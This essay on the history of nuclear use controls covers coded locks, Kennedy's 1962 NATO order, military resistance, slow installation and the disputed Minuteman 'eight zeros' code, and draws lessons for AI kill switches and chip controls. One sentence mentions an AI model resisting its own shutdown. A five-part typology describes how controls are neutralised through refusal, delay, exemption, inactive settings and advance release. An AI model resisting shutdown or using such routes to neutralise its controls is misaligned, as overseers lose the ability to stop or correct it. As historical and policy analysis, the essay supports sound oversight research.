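# Why Operators Undermine Built-in Use Controls, and What the Nuclear Record Means for AI Kill Switches

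## What use controls are and what operators want from them

A use control is a device, code or rule that stops a dangerous system from working without authority while still letting authorised people use it. The term comes from nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, engineers at US weapons laboratories began building coded locks for bombs and warheads, and many of the officers who had to make those weapons work disliked the idea. They argued against the locks, delayed them, won exemptions from them or, by some accounts, set them so that they blocked nothing. Governments and companies now propose similar controls for artificial intelligence (AI), and the people who run the chips and models will have to work under them much as missile crews did. How well the nuclear history predicts their behaviour depends on distinctions that people often blur when they talk about "kill switches" and "nuclear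 codes".

### Use control, safety and security

The US Department of Defense's nuclear weapon safety manual, *DoD 3150.2-M* (1996), defined use control as the measures that allow authorized use of a nuclear weapon and "prevent or delay unauthorized use." A steel box welded shut around a warhead would prevent unauthorized use, but it would not be a use control under this definition, because it would also prevent use ordered by the president.

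The manual uses "prevent" in a weaker sense than ordinary speech does. The Department took it to mean making an event as unlikely as possible, without promising that it will never happen, and under the definition delay is enough. In *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, a paper on nuclear command systems, the political scientist Vipin Narang (2019) likewise writes that officials have always acknowledged that the coded locks only provide a delay.

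Use control is related to safety and security but distinct from both. Safety measures keep a bomb from going off if the aircraft carrying it crashes. Security measures, such as guards, stop thieves who get into the bunker where it is stored. Use control keeps the bomb from arming if the pilot, who is allowed to be near it, decides to drop it without an order. The 1996 manual has separate standards for accidents, inadvertent arming or launch, security, and deliberate arming or launch without an order from competent authority, and use control belongs to the last of these.

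These categories overlap. A lock that stops a rogue pilot also slows a thief, and the current Department of Defense standards, *DoDI 3150.02* (2024), put unauthorised access and unauthorised actions under one heading, "by physical or digital means". The pilot matters more than the thief in the history of operators' objections, because operators know that use controls guard partly against the people who lawfully hold the weapon.

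Outsiders can also check less about use control than about safety. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), the order that now governs the agency that designs and builds US warheads, sets public figures for safety. The chance of a premature nuclear detonation may not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident. The corresponding figures for use control, which state how long the equipment must hold out, are in a classified attachment. The public record on use control therefore consists mostly of decisions, memoranda and recollections, with very little about how well the devices perform.

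### The always/never problem

A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders it and never work otherwise. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, says people inside the US nuclear establishment call this the "always/never rule". According to Lewis and Tertrais's *Pressing the Button* (2019), a survey of how nuclear-armed states plan to launch their weapons, the political scientist Peter Feaver made the tension between the two demands famous as a dilemma.

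Suppose a submarine is on patrol with missiles meant for retaliation, and an attack destroys the capital before anyone can send an order. If the missiles need a code that only the capital holds, the crew cannot retaliate, and an enemy who knows this has a reason to strike the capital first. If the crew can launch without the code, it can retaliate, but it could also mistake a radio failure for the capital's destruction and fire. Any step that reduces one of these risks increases the other.

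Engineers say that a system will "fail safe" if it stops working when the signal stops. Narang contrasts this with a force that will "fail deadly", whose holders can still fire when no leader is left to give the order. To an operator, failing safe can look like failure. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1988) on communications with missile submarines stated that nobody may use the weapon without a positive command, so the weapon is ineffective if communications fail.

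The severity of the dilemma depends on communications and warning time. If radio links survive an attack and warning systems give the president a few more minutes, a code can stay in the capital and still reach the crew in time. A state with fragile links runs a much greater risk that the same lock will block an authorized launch. So an operator's complaint that a lock will make the weapon useless is partly a testable claim about communications.

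### Locks, codes and pairs of people

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock in or on a nuclear weapon that must receive the right code before anyone can arm the weapon. An enable code unlocks a missile so that it will accept a launch command. The 1996 manual lists PALs as a feature of warheads, and the coded system that intercontinental missiles need before launch as a feature of the weapon system around the warhead. A missile can therefore have a lock while its warhead has none. Popular accounts often call both kinds of lock PALs.

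Lewis and Tertrais distinguish these from a third kind of code, the authentication code, which proves that the person giving an order has the right to give it. A crew can use it to recognise and refuse a false order, but because it doesn't unlock anything, it can't stop a crew that wants to fire.

The two-person rule, which needs no code, forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls. The Department of Defense's version requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a weapon, each of whom must know the task well enough to notice when the other does something wrong. Specific safety rules can grant exceptions. The rule works by splitting the ability to use a weapon between people, who would have to conspire to misuse it.

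Lewis and Tertrais draw from this a distinction between the authority to use a nuclear weapon and the ability to use it. Law and politics determine who has the authority, which sits near the top in nearly every nuclear-armed state. The ability is physical, and without a lock it belongs to whoever has the weapon. A PAL moves some of that ability up towards the people with authority.

### The operator and the controlling authority

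The operator is the person or organisation that holds the system and must make it work, such as a missile crew, a cloud company or an AI laboratory. The controlling authority is the body that orders a use control or holds its code, such as a president, a regulator or sometimes a supplier. One organisation can be both. For example, an air force headquarters that holds its crews' codes is a controlling authority to the crews and an operator to the president.

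Presidents and field commanders see permissive action links (PALs) differently. A president wants them to prevent a war from starting without his authorization. Sandia Lab News, the newspaper of the laboratory that developed PALs, describes them as a practical way to give the Kennedy administration the presidential control it wanted over weapons that its predecessor had shared with NATO allies. For a commander in the field, a PAL adds a part that can break and a message that has to get through before the weapon can be used. Eric Schlosser's *Almost Everything in Dr. Strangelove Was True* (Common Dreams, 2014) reports that the American military feared PALs would make its weapons less reliable.

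Some objections to use controls were about trust rather than reliability. In an undated article for the Naval Submarine League, which supports the US submarine force, one writer complained that people who want PALs on Trident submarines do not understand "special trust and confidence", a phrase from officers' commissions, and that some of them even question the crews' sanity. Engineers can address doubts about reliability by building a better switch, but it is harder to see what design would satisfy someone who finds the switch itself insulting.

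The official rules reflect the operator's worry. The Department of Energy's 2026 order defines use control as allowing "timely" authorised use, and it requires use control measures to be consistent with the military's operational requirements. It also uses the term "denial of authorized use" for any unauthorised act that would keep a weapon from working when the proper authority wants it. That term covers sabotage and not a faulty lock, but either can leave a commander with a missile that will not fly. An officer who objects to a lock is often appealing to the part of the definition about timely use against the part about guarding against unauthorised use.

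The two parties also answer for different failures. A commander whose weapon fails when it is needed has failed at the job. A launch without orders would be a disaster shared by the president and the whole country, and most commanders are sure their own people would never cause one. Bruce Blair, who had been a launch officer for the land-based Minuteman intercontinental missile and later criticized US launch policy, thought the operators' preference had largely won. He held that for much of the Cold War and since, command of the most destructive US forces leaned "much more strongly toward always". Burr (2014), in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, contrasts Blair's judgement with the film's emphasis on balance.

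### The AI counterparts

AI chips are specialised processors that companies use to train and run large models. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into such a chip or its firmware that reports on or limits the chip's use. One of the milder forms, location verification, checks roughly where a chip is and can help detect smuggling. Here the operator is the company running the chips, and the controlling authority is usually a government.

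Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Limits on access to the weights are security when they keep out thieves, but they are closer to use control when they restrict a laboratory's own researchers, who are authorized to be there and need the weights for their daily work.

A shutdown mechanism, popularly called a "kill switch", is the technical and organisational means of stopping a running AI system. A PAL keeps a weapon locked until permission arrives, but a shutdown mechanism has no effect until someone uses it, so an AI system keeps running if its operator does nothing. The mechanism more closely resembles command disablement, a feature of some nuclear weapons that lets people disable critical warhead components. A model that resists its own shutdown is a different problem from an operator who is unwilling to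 use the switch.

When an armed force buys the use of a model from a company, the armed force is the operator, and the company, rather than the state, may be the one trying to set limits.

### Five ways a control loses force

Operators seldom have to break a use control to get rid of it, because it can become ineffective in five ways that don't require tampering.

- *Refusal*: the operator will not accept the control and the system goes without. By Schlosser's account the US Air Force and Navy for years blocked coded switches on the weapons in their sole custody.
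- *Delay*: the control stays on the agenda and arrives late or not at all. In August 1963 the Department of Defense, in *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), held off deciding on locks for Minuteman missiles until it had a feasibility report. That may have been ordinary engineering caution. One memorandum is not enough to tell caution from reluctance.
- *Exemption*: the control exists, but the rule leaves some systems out, as President Kennedy's order for locks left out weapons that were not for NATO forces.
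- *Installed but inactive*: the control is physically present, but its setting, storage or daily routine means that it blocks nothing. The best-known allegation is Blair's, that Minuteman launch codes stood at eight zeros into the early 1970s, which the Air Force denies, as The Diplomat's *Dr. Strangelove and the Insane Reality of Nuclear Command and Control* (2018) records.
- *Lawful release in advance*: the controlling authority gives its permission before the emergency comes. In nuclear affairs the word is predelegation. Knight-Boyle, in *All the King's Weapons*, a history of US launch authority, describes instructions that President Eisenhower approved in 1959. They let certain commanders authorise nuclear weapons against a major attack if they could not reach the president, or had no time to.

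Who is responsible depends on how the control is undermined. A service that refuses a lock, or sets it to block nothing, may be working against its own government. But an exemption needs the controlling authority's consent, and predelegation is that authority's own act, so "undermining" a control covers everything from near disobedience to an instruction approved by a president. Some methods are also harder to detect. An inventory reveals a missing lock but not a useless setting, which can be reported only by someone who knows the setting or the routine around it.

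The distinction between authority and ability also applies to predelegation. A commander with advance authority but no code still cannot arm a weapon that has a working PAL, so predelegation bypasses the lock only when the commander also gets the code or some way of obtaining it. Narang argues that every nuclear state hands over the ability to fire at some point, whether in peacetime or deep into a war, and that states differ only in when they do it.

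The nuclear and AI cases below fall under these five headings, some under more than one. For example, the decision on Minuteman's locks was delayed pending a report, and if Blair was right, the locks were then left open for years.

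## The locks ordered for nuclear weapons in Europe

A president first ordered coded locks for the nuclear weapons that the United States kept in Europe for NATO, the Western military alliance. In the late 1950s the United States began supplying its allies with aircraft and missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and training allied crews to use them. US law required the warheads to stay in American custody short of war, so US soldiers lived on allied bases to guard them. By the start of 1961 about 500 warheads were in Europe for allied forces under this arrangement.

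### Custody on paper

In November and December 1960 Representative Chet Holifield led a subcommittee of five from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw American nuclear programmes for Congress, to see how custody worked. They visited more than fifteen nuclear weapon sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey, with the acting chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that built the weapons. On 15 February 1961 Holifield sent their findings to John F. Kennedy, who had been president for less than four weeks. He warned of the dangers of accident and unauthorised use under what he called the "fictional" custody system (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961). He also complained that the Department of Defense had not given the committee the information it was legally entitled to.

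In September of the following year, Holifield explained what he meant by "fictional" at a secret session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962). He said the Americans had custody in a technical sense, as the Atomic Energy Act required, but for all practical purposes the allies had the weapons, leaving the Americans "just a token custody". The Act referred to transfer and possession rather than custody, and Holifield thought the executive had in some places transferred possession while denying it. He said most members of Congress wrongly believed that the government was obeying the law.

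Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist advising the committee, had seen the problem on an airfield. In Burr's account, which draws on Agnew's filmed recollection, Agnew asked a young American soldier guarding nuclear weapons on German aircraft what he would do if the pilots ran out to take off and nobody had told him it was all right. The soldier did not know. Agnew advised him to "shoot at those things and don't worry about it", meaning the bombs. In another version, the sentry, eighteen years old and alone with a carbine, says he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew tells him to shoot the bombs instead. In both versions, American control of a nuclear weapon depended on one armed soldier.

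State Department officials distrusted the committee's account because they thought its members had found in Europe what many of them had hoped to find. General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, also disputed a claim about Turkey, where the army had seized power in May 1960. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified records, the committee's staff claimed that he had twice almost ordered all the weapons out of the country during the coup. Norstad said his officers had only checked that the evacuation plans were up to date, and that he had not known about the check at the time. Even if he was right about Turkey, the soldier on the German airfield still had only his gun to stop a take-off.

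### Agnew's coded switch

Agnew proposed putting a coded switch inside every weapon. Holifield remembered the idea as an electronic device with a master control that Americans would hold, in case someone seized the weapons or there was a "Colonel's Revolt". An ally could then have an American bomb on its aircraft without being able to set it off. Agnew took an early version to Washington and showed it to the committee behind closed doors. Two custodians would operate it, each knowing only half the code, so the lock itself would enforce the two-person rule.

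Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies while his officials studied the problem, and the Sandia laboratory began developing locks in a hurry. According to Eric Schlosser, the government also renamed the device from "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link", which officials hoped would sound less restrictive to the military. Holifield was still using the old name in September 1962.

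Shipments resumed before the locks were ready. The National Security Archive writes that Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, held up deployments until plans for installing the locks were under way. Notes of a *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962), held on 1 May, record that Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told the committee the president had decided to resume shipments. About 1,000 more warheads would go to Europe, bringing the total for allied forces to roughly 1,580 by July.

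Kennedy's conditions were that the government give top priority to putting locks on the Jupiters, medium-range missiles stationed in Italy and Turkey, and send no weapons for Turkish strike aircraft for the time being. But when Holifield asked about the locks, Gilpatric answered that the shipments would go ahead before anyone installed them. The number of weapons under a system that the committee had called fictional would therefore triple before the locks were in place. Gilpatric argued that the United States had already sold its allies the aircraft and missiles and could not now refuse the warheads, but he admitted that this was putting the cart before the horse. Officials at the briefing also preferred not to publicise the details of custody on alert aircraft until the locks had made custody more effective.

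### Wiesner's memorandum

Four weeks later Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, gave the president a review of what locks could do, how soon and at what price. His memorandum of 29 May 1962 survives as an attachment to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). Wiesner wrote that a lock might serve any of four objectives, and that they became technically harder in this order:

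- protecting weapons against a single deranged person;
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
- preventing American or allied forces from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle;
- making sure that nobody could use a weapon after seizing it by force.

He did not recommend one. He thought that existing precautions partly dealt with the threat of a deranged individual, and that the available technology could not fully deal with a forcible seizure. The legal question was outside his brief. So he asked how quickly the government could install the best equipment available, which he admitted "leaves something to be desired". He expected it to give "probably decisive" protection against a deranged individual and to deter military units from acting on their own.

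The AEC had worked out the time and cost of five programmes, each wider than the one before.

| Alternative | Weapons that would get locks | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert | June 1963 |
| 2 | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | October 1963 |
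| 3 | All weapons for allied forces, including the British ones | December 1963 |
| 4 | The same, plus US weapons committed to NATO, except those on US delivery systems based in Britain | March 1964 |
| 5 | The same, plus the US weapons in Britain and those for naval attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | August 1964 |

The widest programme would cost about $23 million. Wiesner called the expense relatively small and told the president that he could choose on policy grounds alone.

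Even the widest programme had no lock for the Davy Crockett, a very small nuclear weapon meant for troops near the front. Some aircraft bombs and the warheads for longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock, but other bombs and the short-range missiles would get only mechanical combination locks. Wiesner described the mechanical locks as an interim measure until engineers had something better.

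Wiesner then addressed the objection he evidently expected from the military. People had asked whether hurried installation would make the weapons less reliable, and he believed they now generally agreed that it would not. A locked weapon would still be useless if the code did not arrive from a higher headquarters. He considered this a problem of communication and management, whose difficulty depended on how far up the chain of command the code was kept. In the simplest arrangement, he argued, the code could reach any place that a launch order could.

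Wiesner also wrote that, if circumstances demanded it, the government could give the number to the American custodian with the unit in the field and "revert to the state of readiness and control that exists today". This sentence probably did more than any other in the memorandum to make the locks tolerable to commanders. A lock would restrain everyone on the base if the number stayed at a distant headquarters, but once the custodian had the number, it would restrain only the people he withheld it from. Even that may have been more control than Wiesner's sentence implied, since the German pilot in Agnew's story would still have been unable to arm the bomb. But Wiesner had said a lock might also guard against American soldiers acting on their own, and this arrangement would not do that, because the weapon would be as available to its American custodian as it had been before the lock was fitted.

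The people building the locks still did not know where the code would be kept. General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, visited the laboratories that year and reported on them in *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* (1962). Sandia was concentrating on a fairly simple lock for the Jupiters. Livermore was working on a more ambitious system that would take several years and need a special communications network to get the code to the weapon in time. Taylor found that the scientists at both laboratories had set their own objectives. Nobody had told them which weapons to protect, how much time they had, or who in the chain of command would hold the code.

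### Kennedy's order

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the fifth alternative. His order committed the government to buy locks for "all nuclear weapons now dispersed and to be dispersed to NATO commands", whether the weapons were for American or allied forces. He told the secretary of defense to submit an installation schedule "at the earliest feasible time", and to consult the secretary of state about the political problems of assigning some weapons to US forces and others to allies. The AEC was to begin urgent research into more advanced locks.

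The order had broad coverage but specified little else. Kennedy set no deadline, although the memorandum he was approving gave August 1964 as the expected date. He also did not say which of Wiesner's four objectives the locks were to meet or decide who would hold the codes. Those decisions went to people in the Department of Defense who were responsible for keeping the weapons ready.

### The objections of September 1962

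The money had to come from a supplementary appropriation, and on 18 September the Joint Committee discussed the subject with General Lyman Lemnitzer. He was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, and was about to replace Norstad as NATO's supreme commander in Europe, which would put the weapons under his command.

Lemnitzer agreed that locks served a useful purpose in certain areas, by which he meant places where foreigners might get at a weapon. The Chiefs worried about extending locks too quickly beyond those areas, or at all to weapons strictly in American custody. Lemnitzer said that communications in a nuclear war would be "tenuous". He did not want American forces to have nuclear weapons "only to find them inoperative" because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters or communications had failed. A device that the government rushed through could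 leave the United States "disarmed in effect".

Holifield said he was glad to hear it and cited one base where the inspectors had found the Americans relying on commercial and local telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris. Lemnitzer replied that better systems would be working before the end of the year, so his objection was partly to the telephone systems in use in 1962.

Wiesner pointed out that a code can travel wherever an order can. A commander who has lost his headquarters has lost the source of both, and without an order he is not supposed to fire. Lemnitzer's fear is strongest if the order gets through but the code does not, because they came by different routes or at different times, or if the commander has advance authority to fire but no code. Lemnitzer did not separate these cases in his testimony, but he called the choice between adequate control and sufficient responsiveness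 a dilemma that required the best brains in the country.

Holifield also objected, which is more surprising because his committee had started the campaign for locks. He told Lemnitzer that the administration had gone further than the committee had anticipated. The committee's members disliked putting locks on weapons aboard American ships and in American custody, where they might cause "operational obstruction or delay" for no good reason. The committee had wanted protection against saboteurs, spies and coups. Holifield had just read that machine-gun bullets had hit the car of the French president, Charles de Gaulle. He spoke at length about what might follow in France if de Gaulle were killed, but he did not have the same worry about an American crew.

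The legislators who were supposed to check the military largely agreed with it about American weapons. The committee had also told the president that it feared a decision to fit locks to every system before anyone had operational experience with them. White House, State and Defense officials had been telling the committee that the United States should treat its own forces and its allies' forces alike in its nuclear plans, but Holifield rejected this as a misreading of what NATO was for. Locks on allied weapons alone would have shown the allies that Washington distrusted them, so the wider order was easier to defend to the West German or Turkish government than to Congress.

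The transcript may understate the military's case. Lemnitzer approved corrections to his remarks in October, before a final copy went back to the committee, and he was speaking to people who were congratulating him on his new post.

The Joint Chiefs had argued more bluntly in writing that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness," according to Schlosser. They considered the weapons in Europe "adequately safe, within the limits of the operational requirements imposed on them". Schlosser writes that Norstad, all the services and the head of the Strategic Air Command also opposed the locks.

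The Chiefs' argument is hard to fault as a claim about one loaded aircraft on one runway, since a lock adds a step. The phrase "within the limits of the operational requirements" is more suspect, because it makes the standard of safety depend on how fast the military wants to be. By this reasoning, if a plan requires bombs to sit on allied aircraft with the pilots nearby, then bombs in that position are adequately safe. The view persisted for a long time, and the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) still described quick reaction and swift release as "not by any means compatible" with protection against inadvertent detonation or launch.

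That history also helps to explain why officers took the proposal badly. For years after 1945, civilians at the AEC held the country's nuclear weapons, and the services argued that they could not be ready to use them without having custody. In 1947 General Brereton, who chaired the military's liaison committee with the AEC, told the agency that the armed forces needed "actual custody" of completed weapons. The Department of Defense did not win full custody of the weapons at its own storage sites until 1959. Less than two years later, Agnew proposed leaving the bombs with soldiers but possibly giving the lock combinations to someone else.

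### Why commanders came round

The usual explanation for the military's eventual acceptance of locks is that they gave commanders more freedom to move their weapons. An enemy might destroy or capture many nuclear weapons at once if they were concentrated in a few guarded storage sites, so in a crisis a commander would want to spread them out. Without locks, every truckload leaving a site would put a usable weapon in the hands of another small group of people, some of them close to the front or among allied troops. Locks allowed the commander to disperse the weapons early and send the code later, if at all.

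The Chiefs had measured readiness as the time between an order and an explosion, but it also depends on where political leaders will allow weapons to be sent. Kennedy had held back warheads for more than a year because he did not trust the custody arrangements, and an unlocked bomb in an American depot is of little use to a squadron in Germany. A lock could therefore increase both safety and readiness, but only for a military whose dispersal of weapons had been restricted. Even in 1962, the bargain of locks for dispersal was loose, since shipments resumed before the locks arrived. It would not have appealed to a service whose weapons were already at sea or in silos and did not need to be dispersed.

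This kind of acceptance also depends on who holds the code. A commander who can release the code himself gains flexibility and gives up almost nothing, but if he must wait for Washington to release it, he still has Lemnitzer's problem.

### The slow rollout

At first the programme had money and official backing. On 22 March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* placed it among the government's most urgent work. But by the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, only some locks had been in place, and none on the Jupiters in Turkey, which were supposed to get them first. During the crisis the Joint Chiefs, on Kennedy's orders, instructed the American commander in Turkey to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone fire them without the president's explicit permission. Agnew had given the sentry in Germany much the same instruction. The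 United States withdrew the Jupiters in 1963.

In July 1964, a month before the expected completion date, the deputy secretary of defense wrote to Bundy about the "modified installation" of locks on various weapons systems. The letter is listed in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, an online collection of records on presidential control of nuclear weapons. The letter's title suggests that the department was still changing the plan that late.

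Ten years later, Greece and Turkey, which both had American nuclear weapons on their soil, came close to war. On 15 July 1974 the military government in Greece organised a coup in Cyprus, and on 20 July Turkey invaded the island. Thomas Reed, a former weapons designer who became secretary of the Air Force in 1976, described in his memoir *At the Abyss* (2004) an armed quarrel that year between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey. He wrote that it led the secretary of defense to discover that many of the tactical weapons, the shorter-range ones meant for the battlefield, had no PALs, and that some of the two countries' commanders wanted to get hold of them.

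The official records are consistent with this account but don't confirm the part about the locks. According to the OSD Historical Office's *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank*, a chapter of the Pentagon's own history, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger gave US European Command an order as Turkish troops landed. Censors have removed the description of what he ordered, but the remaining text refers to "aircraft in Greece and Turkey" and "surface-to-air missiles in Greece". The most likely reading is that he ordered nuclear warheads taken off them. In a telephone call reproduced by the National Security Archive, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger assured the British foreign secretary that the weapons in both countries "had been secured". He could have meant that soldiers had moved them or put more guards around them, so his assurance is not evidence that they had locks.

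The worry returned in August 1975, after Congress had cut off military aid to Turkey and the Turks had begun closing American installations. Schlesinger told President Gerald Ford that the government might claim there had been a mistake and remove the weapons, to avoid a "nasty incident". General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said a couple of Turks had wandered into what were probably the storage areas. If the American officer in charge could not reach anyone outside, he "has the discretion to start shooting", and Brown wanted to limit that instruction to an obvious raid. Brown judged that the Turks had behaved responsibly throughout and made no move against the weapons. But nearly fifteen years after the committee's inspection, the officer on the spot still had an instruction that let him shoot, whether or not the weapons also had a better safeguard. If they had working locks,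 with the code kept elsewhere, the locks reassured Ford, Schlesinger and Brown less than Wiesner would have hoped.

### When the work was finished

Accounts of when the deployment ended differ by years. Wiesner expected it to finish in August 1964. According to Reed's chronology, the weapons in Europe did not all have PALs until about 1976, two years after the Cyprus crisis and fourteen after Kennedy's order. *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons*, Peter Stein and Peter Feaver's 1987 history of the devices, suggests an even later date, reporting that about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks in 1981.

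Part of the conflict comes from what people count as a PAL. Some lists of PAL types begin with the mechanical combination lock. Kennedy's order counted it too, because the alternative he chose relied on such locks for some bombs and short-range missiles. By that standard, every weapon could have had a PAL by 1976 even if half of them still had mechanical locks in 1981. If only electromechanical and later coded locks count, the work was about half done in 1981, and 1976 is too early a date for its completion.

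The definition also affects how to interpret what Schlesinger discovered in 1974. Weapons "without PALs" might have had no lock at all, which would mean that the services had left a presidential order unfulfilled for twelve years. They might instead have had combination locks that Reed did not count as PALs. The second reading reflects better on the military, but it fits badly with Reed's statement that the job was completed in two more years, since so many mechanical locks were still in place in 1981. The first reading is therefore somewhat more likely, at least for some of the weapons.

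It is also unclear from the dates who caused the delay. Engineers had to design new locks for old weapons, some of which had very little room for them, and the armed services had other work to do. But reluctance among commanders would have produced much the same timetable. Cost is a weak explanation, because Wiesner had estimated the whole programme at about $23 million and the White House had given it the highest priority. In 1981, about half the weapons in Europe still had the mechanical locks that Wiesner had offered in 1962 as an interim measure.

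## Minuteman missiles and the code of eight zeros

President Kennedy's 1962 order to put locks on nuclear weapons in Europe did not cover the Minuteman intercontinental missiles that the Air Force was about to put into silos in the American interior. No ally had access to them. They belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the Air Force that ran the country's long-range bombers and missiles. Two American officers in an underground launch control centre oversaw ten missiles, and five centres made up a squadron of fifty.

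The most famous story about nuclear use controls is that until 1977 the secret code for a lock in those centres was 00000000, and every crew knew it. Documents support some of this story, but much of the rest depends on one former officer's account, and the Air Force denies that the code was eight zeros.

### Hundreds of missiles before a decision

The Air Force was considering the risk of unauthorised launch more than a year before the first Minuteman missile was ready. In August 1961, a manager of the Minuteman programme sent Boeing and other contractors a directive on "unauthorized launch protection". The message is listed in the *Fletcher Committee Report* (2016), a redacted file of the programme's papers. A preliminary study from the same month covered both protection against inadvertent launch and "improved selective launch flexibility", presumably the ability to fire some missiles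 and hold back the rest.

The first Minuteman went on alert on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, according to a history of alert duty by Strategic Air Command (SAC, 1991). SAC had 372 Minuteman missiles by the end of 1963 and 698 a year later. On 10 August 1963, the Department of Defense was still putting off its decision on locks for Minuteman. The postponement meant that SAC deployed hundreds of missiles while the question of locks was open, but the motive for it is not documented.

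### Blair's account

Bruce Blair served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, including as a Minuteman II launch officer in Montana. The National Park Service's *Bruce Blair* also reports that he directed a review of nuclear command for a congressional research office in the 1980s, and that the Department of Defense judged the draft too sensitive for Congress and shredded every copy. He later co-founded Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons. He therefore knew the launch centres first-hand, but the dispute over his review and his opposition to nuclear weapons also gave him reasons to criticise the Pentagon.

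In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) described a conversation with Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under Kennedy and Johnson. McNamara told him that he had personally seen to the installation of locks on the Minuteman force and thought them essential to central control. Blair replied that the locks were there but everyone knew the combination. Blair reported that McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged" and demanded to know who had authorised it.

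Blair is the only witness to this exchange. Even if he recorded it perfectly, it shows only what McNamara had believed about the locks. McNamara learned about the zeros from Blair, so his anger isn't independent evidence of them.

According to Blair, SAC "quietly decided" to set the locks to all zeros to get round them, and had still not changed the setting when he served. Under the launch checklist, crews had to check that nobody had dialled in any other digit by mistake. Blair wrote that SAC worried much less about an unauthorised launch than about the locks, which might interfere with a wartime order. Blair (2008) added in *Blair on The Ever-Ready Nuclear Misileer* that commanders feared an attack on the leadership would leave nobody to authorise a launch, and that they bypassed the codes without telling the Pentagon or the White House.

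That motive is plausible, but only one witness gives it as the reason for the zeros. *The Nuclear Launch Code* (Commonplace Facts, 2020) reports that the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis reviewed information from Blair and judged him right about "the major historical narrative". Lewis meant that the Air Force, and SAC in particular, had generally resisted technical safeguards for fear that they would make the weapons harder to use. His judgement makes Blair's explanation more believable, but it doesn't show that anyone at SAC chose the zeros for that reason.

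### The Air Force's denial

The story spread widely only at the end of 2013, through retellings such as Gizmodo's *For 20 Years the Nuclear Launch Code at US Minuteman Silos Was 00000000* (2013). When the House Armed Services Committee then asked whether it was true, the military replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile. *Foreign Policy* reported the reply in January 2014, and Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* repeated it. The military added that enabling a missile and launching it are separate processes and, in Commonplace Facts' summary, that launch codes are not stored in the control centres.

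Blair (2015) responded by quoting two technical manuals and SAC's own history for 1977. He accused the Air Force of describing the procedure as if it had been the same throughout the 1970s, even though both the equipment and the procedure had changed in 1977.

He also argued that the Air Force had been falsely reassuring people since 1962, when it called Minuteman's safety perfect. He quoted a crew manual's warning from that year that, after a certain alarm, one more error could start a countdown. If that happened, he wrote, SAC's last resort was to park a truck on the silo lid and hope the truck would fall in and crush the missile. This is a reason to be sceptical of Air Force assurances, but it concerns accidents and is not evidence about the zeros.

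### A switch position or a code

Blair's best evidence is a version of the Minuteman II manual that took effect in June 1973, while he was in the service. It pictures the panel used to unlock the missiles, with its eight small code dials all set to zero, and the accompanying text describes zeros as the setting "under normal conditions". This is documentary evidence that the dials were kept at 00000000 from day to day in 1973. Blair chose the quotations, but he gave page numbers that the Air Force could check.

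The evidence for earlier years is thinner. The manual first came out in 1969, and the instruction about the zeros is in a paragraph numbered 3-33A, which suggests that someone inserted it later. Blair is therefore the only source for the zeros in the 1960s, and he did not join until 1972.

The phrase "under normal conditions" also allows for a different setting in war. Blair replied that the zeros stayed in place during a launch too, as he and thousands of other former crew members could attest. The launch checklist included turning a switch on the panel, but no earlier step for entering a code. This omission is strong evidence, because launch crews drilled until they followed such lists automatically. It is a little odd, though, that Blair did not quote the instruction to double-check the zeros, the most memorable detail of his 2004 essay.

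According to the manual, when the officer turned the switch, a "secure code" became available to a second panel, which sent the command to the missile. This wording suggests how the Air Force and Blair could both be literally right. If the equipment held a real code, the zeros may have been only the dial position that let it through. That would fit the Air Force's statement to Congress that no missile received eight zeros as a code. It would also fit Blair's memory that crews unlocked their missiles with the dials at zero and without any secret from outside.

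The panel that SAC installed in 1977 gives this reading some support. Its dials also had an everyday setting, a letter and a number repeated six times. This setting was clearly not the unlock code, because the 1978 manual required the crew to replace it with the code before launching.

Alternatively, the equipment may have checked the digits. Blair seems to have thought so, since he wrote that crews knew their missiles would not accept a launch command without the eight-digit code. In that case, 00000000 was a real combination and the denial was false. The passages Blair quotes fit either arrangement, so whether the zeros were the code remains disputed.

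Another objection comes from a reader's comment on Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*, a hobbyist history of the launch centres. The reader, who seems to have known the equipment, wrote that the code could never have been eight zeros because the panel had only six dials. The reader was probably describing the panel used from 1977 on, since the one in the 1973 manual had eight dials. The reader also wrote that the code had been kept at various times in a sealed pouch in the centre's safe, at the wing's command post and at SAC headquarters. If it was in the safe in 1973, the code was not eight zeros, but that year's checklist would then have needed a step for entering it, and Blair found none.

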